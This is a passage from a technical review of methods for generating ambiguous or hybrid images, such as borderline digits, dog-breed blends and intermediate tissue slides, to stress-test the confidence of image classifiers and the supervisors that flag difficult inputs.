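Here z is a random code, G(z) is the image that the generator makes from it, and C is the classifier's output. L_GAN is low when the discriminator classifies the image as real. The other term is the confusion distance multiplied by a weight α. If α is 30, an image with an output of 0.9 adds 12 to the loss, and one with an output of 0.6 adds only 3. A larger α brings the images closer to the boundary but gives relatively less weight to whether the discriminator classifies them as real. After training, making a new image takes one pass through the generator instead of a search.

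The two terms conflict even if the images have no visible flaws, because the discriminator learns from real data that contain hardly any borderline digits. Suppose 2% of the real digits and 46% of the generated ones get an output between 0.4 and 0.6. With equal numbers of real and generated digits, the chance that a digit in this range is real is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.46), or about 4%. A good discriminator can therefore learn to reject such digits for their ambiguity alone, and FID has much the same bias.

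### What the Gaussian loss controls

In GASTeNv2, Teixeira and colleagues made two changes. They replaced a linear layer in the generator and another in the discriminator with convolutional layers, and they replaced the confusion-distance term with

α · [½ log σ² + (C(G(z)) − 0.5)² / (2σ²)].

This is a Gaussian loss centred on 0.5, with a variance σ² that the researchers choose in advance. They describe α as the balance between realism and ambiguity, and σ² as the tolerance for outputs away from 0.5. If the outputs were normally distributed around 0.5 with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), about 68% of them would lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With a variance of 0.005, about 84% would.

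However, α and σ² act as a single control. The term ½ log σ² is a constant, so it doesn't affect training, and the rest of the formula depends only on the ratio of α to σ². The table shows what the rest adds to the loss.

| Output | α = 1, σ² = 0.01 | α = 1, σ² = 0.005 | α = 0.5, σ² = 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

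Teixeira and colleagues tested the settings in both the first and last columns, but these train the generator identically, because halving σ² is the same as doubling α. The loss is lowest when every output is exactly 0.5, whatever σ² is, so σ² doesn't set a target spread for the outputs.

The confusion distance pushes an output toward 0.5 equally hard from any distance, while the squared term in the Gaussian loss pushes harder the further away the output is. Teixeira and colleagues got the lowest ACD for their largest classifier with α = 30 for the confusion distance, and with α = 1 and σ² = 0.005 for the Gaussian loss. With these settings, the Gaussian loss pushes harder than the confusion distance on outputs more than 0.15 from 0.5, and more gently on closer ones.

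The centre can also be moved. For example, a centre of 0.7 would suit a test that uses digits like the one that 70 out of 100 writers meant as an 8. The same change would work with the confusion distance.

### The measured trade-off

Teixeira and colleagues compared the designs on MNIST 5s and 3s, using three small convolutional classifiers with 1, 2 and 4 filters in their first layer. After one pass through the training data, the classifiers had accuracies of 91.9%, 94.4% and 96.3%. For each classifier and design, the researchers picked the settings with the lowest ACD, then generated 10,000 images. The table shows the results for the largest classifier, with ACD values from the step of choosing the settings.

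| | FID | ACD | Images with an output between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | 11.8 | 0.33 | 1,579 |
| New architecture, confusion distance | 24.7 | 0.13 | 4,595 |
| New architecture, Gaussian loss | 32.8 | 0.11 | 5,074 |

(The paper's abstract credits the original architecture with the "highest" FID scores. It actually has the lowest, which are the best.)

The new architecture nearly tripled the number of low-confidence images and doubled FID. The Gaussian loss increased the number of images by another 10% and FID by about a third. For the smallest classifier, the Gaussian loss produced fewer low-confidence images (6,613 instead of 6,756) and a worse FID (26.6 instead of 20.5). Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that it has no immediate advantage in these scores. They prefer it for its adjustable tolerance, but the confusion-distance loss can also be adjusted,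 through α.

Because more ambiguous sets get worse FID scores, it is fairer to compare only the low-confidence images from each design. For the smallest classifier, these images had an FID of 9.2 with the original design, 20.1 with the new architecture and 26.1 with the Gaussian loss. So the original design did better even at similar levels of ambiguity. Its lead may be understated, because its score came from only 2,620 images and FID tends to be higher for smaller sets.

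The original design's shortage of low-confidence images for the other two classifiers is easy to fix, although Teixeira and colleagues treat it as a serious weakness. With the largest classifier, generating about 13,000 images instead of 10,000 would have produced enough low-confidence images to calculate FID, and about 29,000 would have matched the new architecture's 4,595. A trained generator makes small digit images very quickly, so a tester can generate extra and discard those the classifier is confident about.

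The new architecture does seem more stable. On an easier task, 7s against 1s, two of the 18 training runs with the original architecture ended in mode collapse, in which a generator produces nearly the same image from every code. None of the runs with the new architecture collapsed. Both collapsed runs had the highest α. Collapse is a natural risk when α is too high, because a generator can satisfy the confusion term perfectly by repeating one borderline digit.

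Teixeira and colleagues also report that the new architecture's FID stayed about the same when they kept only the low-confidence images (24.1, compared with 24.7 for the full set). This result is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly half of the full set was already low-confidence.

The published spreads are small, but they probably don't show how much the results would vary if the generator were retrained. The number of low-confidence images from the original design had a standard deviation of 37 over three runs. Random sampling from one fixed generator would give about 36, so the three runs were probably new samples from the same generator.

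The researchers looked through samples themselves and found the images with outputs near 0.5 both realistic and ambiguous. They also found the quality of images from the old and new architectures very similar. This is hard to reconcile with a doubling of FID unless FID is sensitive to differences that people don't notice or mostly reflects the mix of images. Ratings from people who didn't know which architecture had made each image would help settle this.

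### Finding patterns in low-confidence images

A few thousand borderline digits are too many to inspect one by one. Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, reduce them to a handful of examples. They generate images with GASTeN, keep those with a classifier output between 0.4 and 0.6, and take each image's features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. They then compress the features with UMAP, which keeps similar images close together, and use a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 3 to 15 groups.

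From each group, the researchers pick the medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to the others. The medoid is an image that the generator made, whereas an average of the group could be a blur. They then use the GradientSHAP method to colour each pixel according to the class it supports.

They tried this on five pairs of similar classes, three of digits and two of clothes, with three classifiers for each pair. The silhouette scores were between 0.26 and 0.52, so the groups were only moderately distinct. This score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high for compact, well-separated groups.

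In the best-scoring example, which used a classifier of 7s and 1s, every selected image lacked part of the top of the 7. Gomes and colleagues suggest that the classifier has difficulty learning this feature. But a 7 without much of its top bar looks like a 1 to people too, so the pattern may have more to do with the digits than with the classifier. Running a different classifier on the same images would help distinguish these explanations. AmbiGAN, a later generator from Teixeira and colleagues, is designed in part to find images on which several classifiers have low confidence.

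The images may also have been poor. Gomes and colleagues generated 15,000 images for each classifier, and the filter removed an average of 86% of them. For the images that remained, FID rose by an average of 250 points. In the experiment with 5s and 3s, the same kind of filtering raised FID only from 5.8 to 9.2 for the smallest classifier.

Small samples may explain some of this difference. The filter left about 2,100 images on average, so some sets probably had fewer than 2,048. Noise may also contribute, since at least one of the low-confidence images shown for comparison looked like noise. Gomes and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that GASTeN is inefficient near the boundary. Clustering can't repair bad images, so the typical example from a group of smudged images would also be smudged.

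### Automating the choice of settings

GANs are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and GASTeN adds two more, α and the length of the first training stage. De Jong's (2024) master's thesis, *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Model Performance*, describes AutoGASTeN, which chooses the settings automatically. The user supplies a dataset and two classes, and the program trains GASTeN with different settings and compares the results by FID and ACD.

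De Jong tested several ways of choosing which settings to try. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to predict which settings are promising. Hyperband starts many short training runs, stops the worst and gives the others more time. BOHB combines the two. Bayesian optimisation and BOHB improved on the baseline. For 8s and 0s, for example, FID fell from 12.71 to 10.12 and ACD from 0.42 to 0.34.

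Both scores improved, so the earlier settings weren't the best possible compromise between realism and closeness to the boundary. But an ACD of 0.34 still means an average confidence of 0.84, so the typical image is far from the boundary. AutoGASTeN therefore also has to select low-confidence images from the generator's output, which it collects into datasets for training classifiers that can decline to answer.

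### Steering a diffusion model between two dog breeds

GASTeN's published tests use small greyscale images. Maryam and colleagues compared generators and found that diffusion models are a more promising starting point for colour photographs. In the research poster *Interpretable Generative Stress Testing*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues present stress test guidance, which uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a publicly available model that generates images from text. They use the method to test ViT-B/16, a vision transformer classifier with 98% accuracy, on the boundary between golden retrievers and Labrador retrievers.

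Stable Diffusion removes noise from a code rather than from pixels, guided by a text prompt for the chosen classes. During this process, stress test guidance estimates the finished code, decodes the estimate into a picture and runs the classifier on it. It then uses the gradient to change the unfinished code slightly, to bring the classifier's output closer to the boundary, and continues to remove noise. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs retraining.

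The poster measures closeness with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KLDB = Σᵢ Bᵢ ln(Bᵢ / pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the classifier's probability for class i, and Bᵢ is the target, which is 0.5 for each of the two retrievers and 0 for every other breed. Classes with a target of 0 contribute nothing to the sum. For an image with 0.48 for golden retriever and 0.42 for Labrador, the divergence is

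0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.48) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.42) = 0.020 + 0.087 ≈ 0.11.

For an image with 0.10 and 0.88, it is

0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.10) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.88) = 0.805 − 0.283 ≈ 0.52.

The score is 0 when each retriever gets exactly 0.50, and it has no upper limit. The other breeds affect it indirectly, because any probability they receive leaves less for the two retrievers. If each retriever gets 0.25 and the other breeds share the remaining 0.50, the divergence is 0.69. Mimicry's score for that output would be perfect.

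The logarithm has another advantage if the guidance uses this divergence or something similar. When a two-class classifier outputs 0.99, a small change in its raw score changes the confusion distance by only about 0.01 times that amount, because softmax is almost flat there, but changes the divergence by 0.49 times that amount. GASTeN's original loss therefore has a very small gradient when the classifier is confident, while the divergence has a much larger one.

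Classifiers often become highly confident before an image is finished. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) examined ordinary guidance, which steers an image toward one class. The most confident quarter of the samples had near-perfect confidence for most of the process, even while the images still lacked fine detail. Guidance toward a class is then weak because the classifier's output can hardly improve. Guidance toward a boundary can still get a strong signal from the divergence, but the classifier's response to a half-finished image of a dog may be a poor predictor of its response to the finished image.

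There is little published evidence on how realistic the dogs are. The poster gives two example scores but no FID or human ratings. In a May 2026 talk, *Stress Testing Models to Understand their Decisions*, Gomes lists a full paper on the method as submitted to the journal *Machine Learning* and warns that synthetic images can introduce new biases.

One slide, on work still in progress, gives "puppies" as an example of a pattern in the low-confidence images. If the pattern is real, it could simply reflect that golden retriever and Labrador puppies can be hard for people to tell apart. The poster leaves open whether images at the boundary are ambiguous, noisy, out-of-distribution or simply hard for the classifier.

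### Other targets for diffusion guidance

Other researchers use similar guidance with different targets, not all of which lead to hybrids. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes two targets used to make images of handwritten digits for an experiment with people. One is maximum entropy in a single network's output. Entropy is 0.69 when the output is split evenly between two digits, but 2.30 when it is split evenly among all ten. This target therefore favours a digit that could be any of the ten over a clean hybrid of an 8 and a 9.

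The other target is maximum disagreement between two networks. If one network classifies an image as "8" with 0.95 confidence and the other classifies it as "9" with 0.95 confidence, the image scores very well, although it isn't close to either network's boundary. It may still be ambiguous to people, but neither network's confidence would reflect the ambiguity.

*GOOD* (2025) instead uses an ordinary classifier to estimate which images are typical of the training data, and steers generation away from them. It can also steer toward images whose features are far from those of their nearest neighbours. The resulting images are useful for testing whether a program detects out-of-distribution inputs. They aren't expected to show two classes, so low confidence on them would have a different cause from low confidence on hybrid images.

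Some methods look for images that a classifier gets wrong, while trying to keep the intended class recognisable. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2026) adds a score for how well an image fits its intended class. This reduces the risk that a misclassified image actually shows a different class, but it also discourages hybrids, which are supposed to fit a second class too.

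*NatADiff* (Collins et al., 2026) also steers images toward errors, using the boundary between the intended class and another one. It measures realism by calculating FID against natural test-time errors, which are ordinary images that classifiers get wrong, and reports a better match than other generative methods achieved. This reference set is better than all real images because it doesn't penalise the generated set simply for containing difficult pictures. It still isn't ideal for hybrids, since a classifier can misclassify a photograph because of, for example, an odd camera angle, without any second class being visible.

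Guidance strength involves a trade-off similar to the one in GASTeN. In *NatADiff*, images made with weak guidance rarely fooled the classifier, while strong guidance made the images less varied. Diffusion models are also slow. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) says they are hard to use for large-scale testing because they need a lot of computation and offer limited control. Discarding most of the images takes little computation with a small GAN but much more with a diffusion model.

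### Combining parts of different animals

A hybrid can also combine parts that each clearly belong to one class, such as the head of a lion and the body of a horse. *Chimera* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion-based system for this. The user supplies a picture of each animal and names the part to take from it. The system cuts out the parts, converts them into codes, uses a trained model to combine the codes into one, and generates the final picture from the combined code. This avoids the straight edges of a pasted rectangle and can put the head in the right place on the body.

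To train the system, Singh and colleagues listed 464 combinations of a part and its source, such as the tail of a lion or the keyboard of a laptop. They joined two to four of these in each of 37,000 text prompts and used an existing image generator to make the images. Ordinary photographs couldn't serve as examples because they don't show hybrids such as a horse with a lion's head.

The same problem affects the measurement of realism. Singh and colleagues report better FID scores than competing systems, but their reference images came from the generator that made the training pictures. A low FID therefore means that the hybrids resemble that generator's output, not necessarily photographs.

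Singh and colleagues also asked people to rate the images from 0 to 10. For hybrids with two or three parts, 150 people rated 25 images from each system, and for hybrids with four parts, 30 people rated 10 images. An automatic score, based on a language model's answers to questions about each picture, was generally higher than the human ratings and separated the systems less clearly. Overall, they report a lead of 14% in how accurately the parts appear and 21% in visual quality.

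The process doesn't use a classifier, so nothing steers these images toward low confidence. That could be an advantage for testing, because the images don't depend on the weaknesses of one classifier, and the tester knows which part came from which animal. But it's unclear how confident a classifier should be about them. Most people who see a lion's head on a horse's body would probably say that the animal is neither a lion nor a horse, rather than being unsure which it is. A softmax classifier with only those two classes can't give that answer.

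## What hybrids have shown about overconfidence and its detection

Classifiers trained only on ordinary images are often very confident about hybrids. Networks with equally low error rates on an ordinary test set can differ widely in their confidence on the same hybrids, so test accuracy doesn't reliably predict this confidence. Low confidence can be a good way to detect hybrids, but the best evidence for this comes from networks whose training data included similar images. It is harder to show that a confident answer is a mistake, because in most of these studies no outside raters judged what the hybrids showed.

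### Fifty classifiers instead of one

GASTeN steers its images toward the boundary of one classifier, which makes them a poor basis for comparing other classifiers. AmbiGAN, the generator that Teixeira and colleagues built for their hubris study, uses the same kind of loss but replaces the single classifier's output with the mean output of 50 small classifiers. These differ in number of layers, size and random initialization, and each is trained on a separate share of the training images. Teixeira and colleagues use the mean to approximate universal ambiguity, which they define as different classifiers all having low confidence in an image.

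They trained generators for three two-class tasks: handwritten 9s and 8s, dresses and T-shirts, and chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. For each task, they chose the settings with the lowest FID. With those settings, the mean output of the 50 classifiers had an ACD between 0.06 and 0.08, so it was usually close to 0.5. They generated three "companion datasets" of 5,000 images per task to use alongside the ordinary test images.

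Steering toward ambiguity raised FID from 11.8 to 34.0 for the clothes but only from 17.3 to 18.6 for the X-rays. The ambiguous X-rays may be as realistic as the generator's ordinary ones, or the network used to compute FID, which was trained on everyday photographs, may barely respond to the difference between healthy and diseased lungs.

### How the hubris score works

Teixeira and colleagues summarise a classifier's outputs on a companion dataset in a single number:

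hubris = 1 − exp(−KL(ŷ | Ref) / KL(U | Ref)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ŷ is the classifier's outputs, Ref is a reference that always equals 0.5, and U is a set of outputs spread uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a hubris of 0. If its outputs are uniformly random, the fraction equals 1 and hubris is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

The formula doesn't work as written, because the divergence of a spread of outputs from a single point is infinite, and the fraction becomes infinity divided by infinity. Sorting the outputs into bins would avoid this, but the score would then depend on the width of the bins and on the small probability given to the bins that Ref leaves empty. The paper doesn't describe the method used instead.

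One simple solution is to treat each output y as a pair of probabilities, y and 1 − y, and to average the divergence of these pairs from an even split:

KL = ln 2 + y ln y + (1 − y) ln(1 − y).

The average is 0.193 for uniformly random outputs and 0.693 for fully confident ones. The table shows the hubris scores that this calculation gives.

| Outputs | ACD | Hubris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
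| All 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Uniformly random | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| All 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| All 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| All 1 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The published results fit this calculation. The highest score in the paper is 0.97, the maximum in the table, although the paper describes a scale that runs to 1. All eight scores measured against 0.5 lie in the range that the calculation allows for their ACD. For example, an ACD of 0.33 allows a hubris between 0.71 and 0.91, and the paper reports 0.80. If the researchers calculated hubris this way, it is close to a rescaled ACD and adds little to the ACD itself.

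### A more accurate classifier with higher confidence

Teixeira and colleagues tested ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer. They started with versions pretrained on large image collections and trained them further on each task.

| | Accuracy on ordinary images | ACD on hybrids | Hubris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, ConvNeXt | 99.95% | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Digits, ViT | 99.07% | 0.39 | 0.89 |
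| Clothes, ConvNeXt | 98.30% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Clothes, ViT | 93.97% | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| X-rays, ConvNeXt | 95.38% | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| X-rays, ViT | 90.63% | 0.41 | 0.92 |

Average confidence is 0.5 plus the ACD, so ConvNeXt averaged 0.98 or 0.99 on images for which the 50 small classifiers averaged close to 0.5. ViT averaged between 0.83 and 0.91. ConvNeXt was about 3 percentage points more accurate than ViT, and its hubris was about 0.10 higher. Teixeira and colleagues conclude that ViT may be the better choice where ambiguity matters, as in medical diagnosis. They suggest that deep architectures such as ConvNeXt may amplify confidence from layer to layer, but comparing two models can't test this.

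The order was the same on AmbiguousMNIST, the older collection of ambiguous digits, where ConvNeXt had a hubris of 0.97 and ViT 0.92, so the ranking doesn't depend only on AmbiGAN's images. But AmbiguousMNIST is an imperfect test, because its makers used networks' uncertainty to select the images. Weiss and colleagues also report that 37% of its supposedly ambiguous images have a label with only one possible class, so high confidence on those images may be correct.

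### Whether the high confidence was a mistake

The 50 classifiers could have a mean output of 0.5 even if each was confident, because they could disagree. The generator's loss and the published ACD depend only on the mean, so neither can distinguish this disagreement from uncertainty. A better check would be to average each classifier's own distance from 0.5. That average would be 0.49 if 25 classifiers output 0.99 for the 9 and the other 25 output 0.01, but 0 if all 50 output 0.5.

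The classifiers are quite likely to disagree here because each learns from so few images. MNIST has about 12,000 training images of 8s and 9s, so an equal split among 50 classifiers leaves about 240 for each. They could easily disagree about an unusual 9 that most people recognise, while a stronger network trained on all 12,000 could classify it correctly with high confidence. If 98 out of 100 people read the digit as a 9, ConvNeXt's typical confidence of 0.98 is correct and ViT's 0.89 is too low.

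Another result suggests that some companion images aren't universally ambiguous. Teixeira and colleagues calculated a relative hubris, which replaces the reference of 0.5 with the output of an ambiguity estimator that wasn't used to train the generator. Relative and absolute hubris would be equal if this estimator had output 0.5 for every image, but relative hubris was lower for both models on all three tasks. On the digits, it was 0.91 instead of 0.97 for ConvNeXt and 0.79 instead of 0.89 for ViT.

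Hubris also doesn't measure how a classifier treats clear images. The paper says a score of 0 indicates that the model perfectly separates certain cases from uncertain ones, but a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every image also scores 0. Dividing all of a classifier's raw scores by four also lowers hubris, without changing any predicted class or making the classifier better at telling hybrids from clear images. For example, an output of 0.98 becomes 0.73, and hubris for a set of such outputs falls from about 0.95 to 0.42. A fair comparison therefore also requires each model's confidence on ordinary images, but the paper gives only its accuracy on them.

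Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems, writing that it may be an oversimplification to let one group of classifiers represent all others, and that human labels could further validate the images, especially the X-rays. They inspected the digits and clothes themselves and found them clearly realistic and ambiguous. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* describes an experiment that collected human labels by asking people to identify digits generated near networks' decision boundaries.

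Even without human labels, we can infer that ConvNeXt is very probably overconfident about the digits. Suppose each companion image was either evenly ambiguous, with a correct confidence of 0.5, or completely clear, with a correct confidence of 1. ConvNeXt's average confidence of 0.98 would then be right only if at most 4% of the images were ambiguous. That is hard to believe, because the set was made to be ambiguous and the researchers found its examples convincing. By the same argument, the limit for ViT is 22%, so ViT is probably overconfident too, but less so.

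The evidence is much weaker for the X-rays. Few people can judge an X-ray by eye, and a generated one has no real patient whose diagnosis could be checked. Asking several radiologists would at least show whether experts are unsure about these images.

### How AmbiGuess makes labelled hybrids

Weiss and colleagues built AmbiGuess, a generator that doesn't use the uncertainty of any classifier under test. It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes. If one autoencoder learned all ten digits, the path from a 0 to a 7 might run through the codes for 4s, and the image in the middle would be a clear 4 rather than a hybrid.

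A second network, the discriminator, pushes the codes of the two classes into separate clusters during training. In a two-dimensional latent space, for example, the 0s could lie around (−3, 0) and the 7s around (3, 0). Hardly any real digits then have a code near (0, 0), and images generated from there tend to have features of both classes.

The discriminator also supplies the labels. It estimates how well a code fits each class, and AmbiGuess scales the two estimates so that they add up to 1. For example, estimates of 0.3 and 0.2 become a label of 60% for one class and 40% for the other.

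To get varied images, AmbiGuess divides the gap between the clusters into a grid and ignores cells where the central image belongs too clearly to one class. Of the remaining cells, it samples more often from those where a small change to the code changes the image a lot.

Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for each of the 45 pairs of classes in MNIST and did the same for Fashion-MNIST. They discarded any whose discriminator assigned fewer than 90% of the real images to the right class. They used the rest to generate 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for each dataset. A task with 1,000 classes would have almost 500,000 pairs, but Weiss and colleagues would train autoencoders only for pairs that people could plausibly confuse, such as a pick-up truck and an SUV.

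### Checking that the images are ambiguous

Weiss and colleagues tested the images on classifiers with four architectures. They trained each architecture once on ordinary images only and once on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous ones. The table shows averages for the ambiguous test images. The "correct" class is the more probable of the label's two classes.

| | Digits, mixed training | Digits, ordinary training | Clothes, mixed training | Clothes, ordinary training |
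| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct class ranked first | 53% | 42% | 51% | 32% |
| Correct class in the top two | 98% | 64% | 94% | 49% |
| Top two are exactly the two classes in the label | 95% | 32% | 87% | 14% |

After mixed training, the classifiers nearly always recognised the two intended digits but ranked the correct one first only about half the time, as expected for images close to an even split. The mixed training hardly affected accuracy on ordinary digits, which was 97% either way. But the classifiers had learned from thousands of images labelled by the same discriminators, so their success shows that the labels are consistent, not necessarily that people would agree with them.

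Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 random images from each collection themselves. They considered only a few of the digits bad. One was a plain 0 with a barely visible slanted line inside it, which was enough for the discriminator to give the digit 1 a high probability. The clothes looked less natural because most pairs of garments have no realistic hybrid, and AmbiGuess mostly overlaid the two items. They leave a larger experiment with human raters to future work.

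### Equal accuracy, different confidence

The classifiers with ordinary training show how networks respond to hybrids they haven't seen before. Three of the four architectures were 99% accurate on ordinary digits, but they differed greatly on ambiguous ones. The entropy values in the table appear to be in bits, so an even split between two digits has an entropy of 1.

| | Entropy, ordinary training | Top two match the label, ordinary training | Entropy, mixed training | Top two match the label, mixed training |
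| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple convolutional network | 1.07 | 46% | 1.48 | 98% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.43 | 21% | 0.99 | 99% |
| DenseNet | 0.31 | 20% | 0.96 | 100% |

With ordinary training, DenseNet was usually confident about ambiguous digits. Its average entropy equalled that of a split of about 94% to 6% between two digits. Its top two classes were the intended pair for only 20% of the images, and its top prediction was the more probable digit in the label for only 35%. This is stronger evidence of overconfidence than a high hubris score, because the network was often confident in a digit that the image wasn't supposed to contain. The evidence still depends on the discriminators' labels, and some of these images may look like a third digit.

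The labels of the test images have an entropy between 0.95 and 1, since their two probabilities differ by at most 0.25. After the mixed training, the average entropy of ResNet-50's and DenseNet's predictions was also in this range, so their uncertainty roughly matched that of the labels. The simple network was too uncertain, with an entropy of 1.48, which means that it gave substantial probability to digits other than the intended two.

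*Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary* (Vlaar, 2021) found that networks with the same accuracy on MNIST can behave differently on images between two digits. The study used a GAN to generate images that change from one digit to another, and tested both networks and human volunteers. More accurate networks misclassified fewer of the images, and their predictions on images that people found difficult varied less between training runs.

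The smaller variation is not clearly an improvement, because runs that agree can still be overconfident, as when they all give 0.99 to the same answer for a digit that divides people evenly. If they all gave 0.5 instead, the networks would have learned something true about the digit. Vlaar says the results raise the question of how networks should behave when an image could plausibly belong to several classes.

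### Sixteen ways to flag a difficult image

Instead of asking whether confidence on hybrids has the right value, one can ask whether it is low enough to set hybrids apart from ordinary images. A component that flags inputs on which a classifier should not be trusted is called a supervisor. Weiss and colleagues compared 16 supervisors on four kinds of difficult image:

- ambiguous images from AmbiGuess
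- adversarially altered images from four standard attacks
- corrupted images, which are real ones with added damage that doesn't change the class
- invalid images, which were clothes for the digit classifiers and digits for the clothes classifiers.

They used the mixed training for all the classifiers and measured how well each supervisor separated difficult images from ordinary ones. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a random difficult image gets a higher warning score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The table gives the scores of six of the supervisors on digits.

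| | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 20 networks, total entropy | 0.97 | – | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 20 networks, disagreement | 0.84 | – | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| DSA | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The first supervisor uses only the classifier's output probabilities. Plain confidence, the largest of these probabilities, did almost as well, with 0.96 for ambiguous digits. DSA and MDSA compare the values an image produces inside the network with those the training images produced, and flag the image if its values are unusual. The autoencoder flags images that it reconstructs badly. Weiss and colleagues left the groups of 20 networks out of the adversarial test because the attacks target a single network.

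Most of the scores were lower for clothes than for digits. Softmax entropy fell to 0.92 for ambiguous images and to 0.61 for adversarial ones. The autoencoder detected every kind of unfamiliar image when the classifier's task was digits, but when the task was clothes, the autoencoder scored 0.49 on invalid images, no better than guessing. Weiss and colleagues explain that an autoencoder trained on detailed pictures of clothes can also reconstruct simple digits.

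### Why the best ambiguity detectors did worse elsewhere

The supervisors measure different things. Softmax entropy is high when a classifier divides its probability between classes, which is the correct response to an ambiguous digit. But a digit classifier may compute similar internal values for a shoe and a 4, and then assign the shoe a high probability of being a 4. Weiss and colleagues suspect that this problem, known as feature collapse, explains the weaker results of softmax-based supervisors on corrupted and invalid images. DSA, MDSA and the autoencoder instead measure how unfamiliar an image is, so a familiar kind of image that fits two classes need not score high.

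The experiment's design makes this contrast sharper than it would often be in practice. Because the training data included ambiguous images from the same generator, the ambiguous test images were familiar to the network. Without those training images, the detectors of unfamiliar images might flag some hybrids too. Softmax entropy might also do worse, since average entropy on ambiguous digits was only 0.73 after ordinary training, compared with 1.22 after mixed training. The 0.97 in the table therefore shows how well a network can recognise a kind of hybrid it has trained on, and is weaker evidence about new kinds.

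A supervisor that can't detect ambiguity would score about 0.5, but some scored well below that. On ambiguous digits, MDSA scored 0.31 and a related method called LSA scored 0.17. Both tended to rate the hybrids as more typical than ordinary digits. A possible reason is that autoencoders produce smooth, average-looking strokes. If so, the classifiers could have learned to lower their confidence on any digit with such strokes, ambiguous or not. Clear digits passed through the same autoencoders would be a useful control, because a classifier that responds to ambiguity should stay confident about them.

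The two scores from the 20 networks matter for AmbiGAN because its loss doesn't distinguish shared doubt from disagreement. On ambiguous clothes, total entropy, which is high in both cases, scored 0.89. The disagreement score reached only 0.57, close to guessing. Shared doubt is therefore a much better sign of ambiguity than disagreement for images that the networks have learned to treat as ambiguous.

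Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers need several different supervisors to catch all four kinds of image. But combining supervisors also produces more false alarms. If two supervisors each wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images, independently of each other, together they flag nearly 10%.

### Filtering out tissue between two cancers

*Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology* describes a test of this kind of filtering on medical images, using artificial tissue slides that fall between two types of lung cancer. The generator was a StyleGAN2 that had learned a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each type. *Slideflow*, a paper about the software used in the study, explains that averaging two such embeddings produces an image between the classes. This changes only the instruction about which class to generate, unlike mixing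 the codes of two particular images.

The researchers measured uncertainty with a method called dropout. They ran the classifier 30 times on each tile, a small square cut from a slide, randomly switching off some of the classifier's internal values each time. The standard deviation of the 30 outputs served as the tile's uncertainty. They discarded tiles whose uncertainty was above a threshold, averaged the predictions for the rest, and used a second threshold to label whole slides as high- or low-confidence. They set both thresholds on training data alone, choosing the values that best separated correct predictions from errors.

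A classifier trained only on real slides gave the in-between tiles outputs spread evenly between the two cancers. The researchers take this to confirm that the tissue is intermediate. But evenly spread outputs mean an average confidence of 0.75, with about a fifth of the tiles above 0.9, so many of the tiles were not boundary images for this classifier. An artificial slide combines 1,000 of them, so its average output should still be close to 0.5.

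The main test added artificial slides with random diagnoses to 500 real ones, in both the training and the validation data. Without filtering, AUC-ROC for telling the two cancers apart fell from 0.939 with no artificial slides to 0.811 when artificial slides made up half the data. Among the slides the filter kept, AUC-ROC stayed between 0.945 and 0.966. The filter let through at most 0.8% of the artificial slides and kept 70.6% to 93.0% of the real ones.

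Most of the fall to 0.811 comes from the test's design. The artificial slides have random diagnoses, which no classifier can predict, so even a classifier that was perfect on real slides and rated every artificial slide in the middle would score only 0.875. The fall therefore doesn't show that the artificial slides made the classifier much worse at diagnosing real cancer. The more informative result is that few artificial slides passed the filter.

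That result may be better than a hospital could expect with unfamiliar ambiguous tissue. The classifier had trained on artificial slides with contradictory diagnoses, so it could have learned that their appearance doesn't predict the diagnosis. It could have identified those slides by their ambiguous tissue or by some trace of the generator. Artificial slides of clear cancers with correct diagnoses would help distinguish these explanations. If the filter rejected those too, it would be detecting artificial images rather than ambiguity.

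Real slides provide some evidence that the uncertainty reflects what the tissue looks like. Two pathologists examined groups of 36 tiles from a separate collection. In a low-confidence group near the boundary between the two cancers, most tiles looked ambiguous. The tiles in another low-confidence group, far from the boundary, showed mostly normal lung with very little tumour. The filter correctly discarded both groups, but low confidence alone didn't distinguish tiles that looked like both cancers from tiles that looked like neither.

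Filtering also raised diagnostic accuracy for patients on the separate collection, from 85.3% across all predictions to 97.5% among the high-confidence ones. But in tests on outside data, up to a third of patients got no confident prediction.

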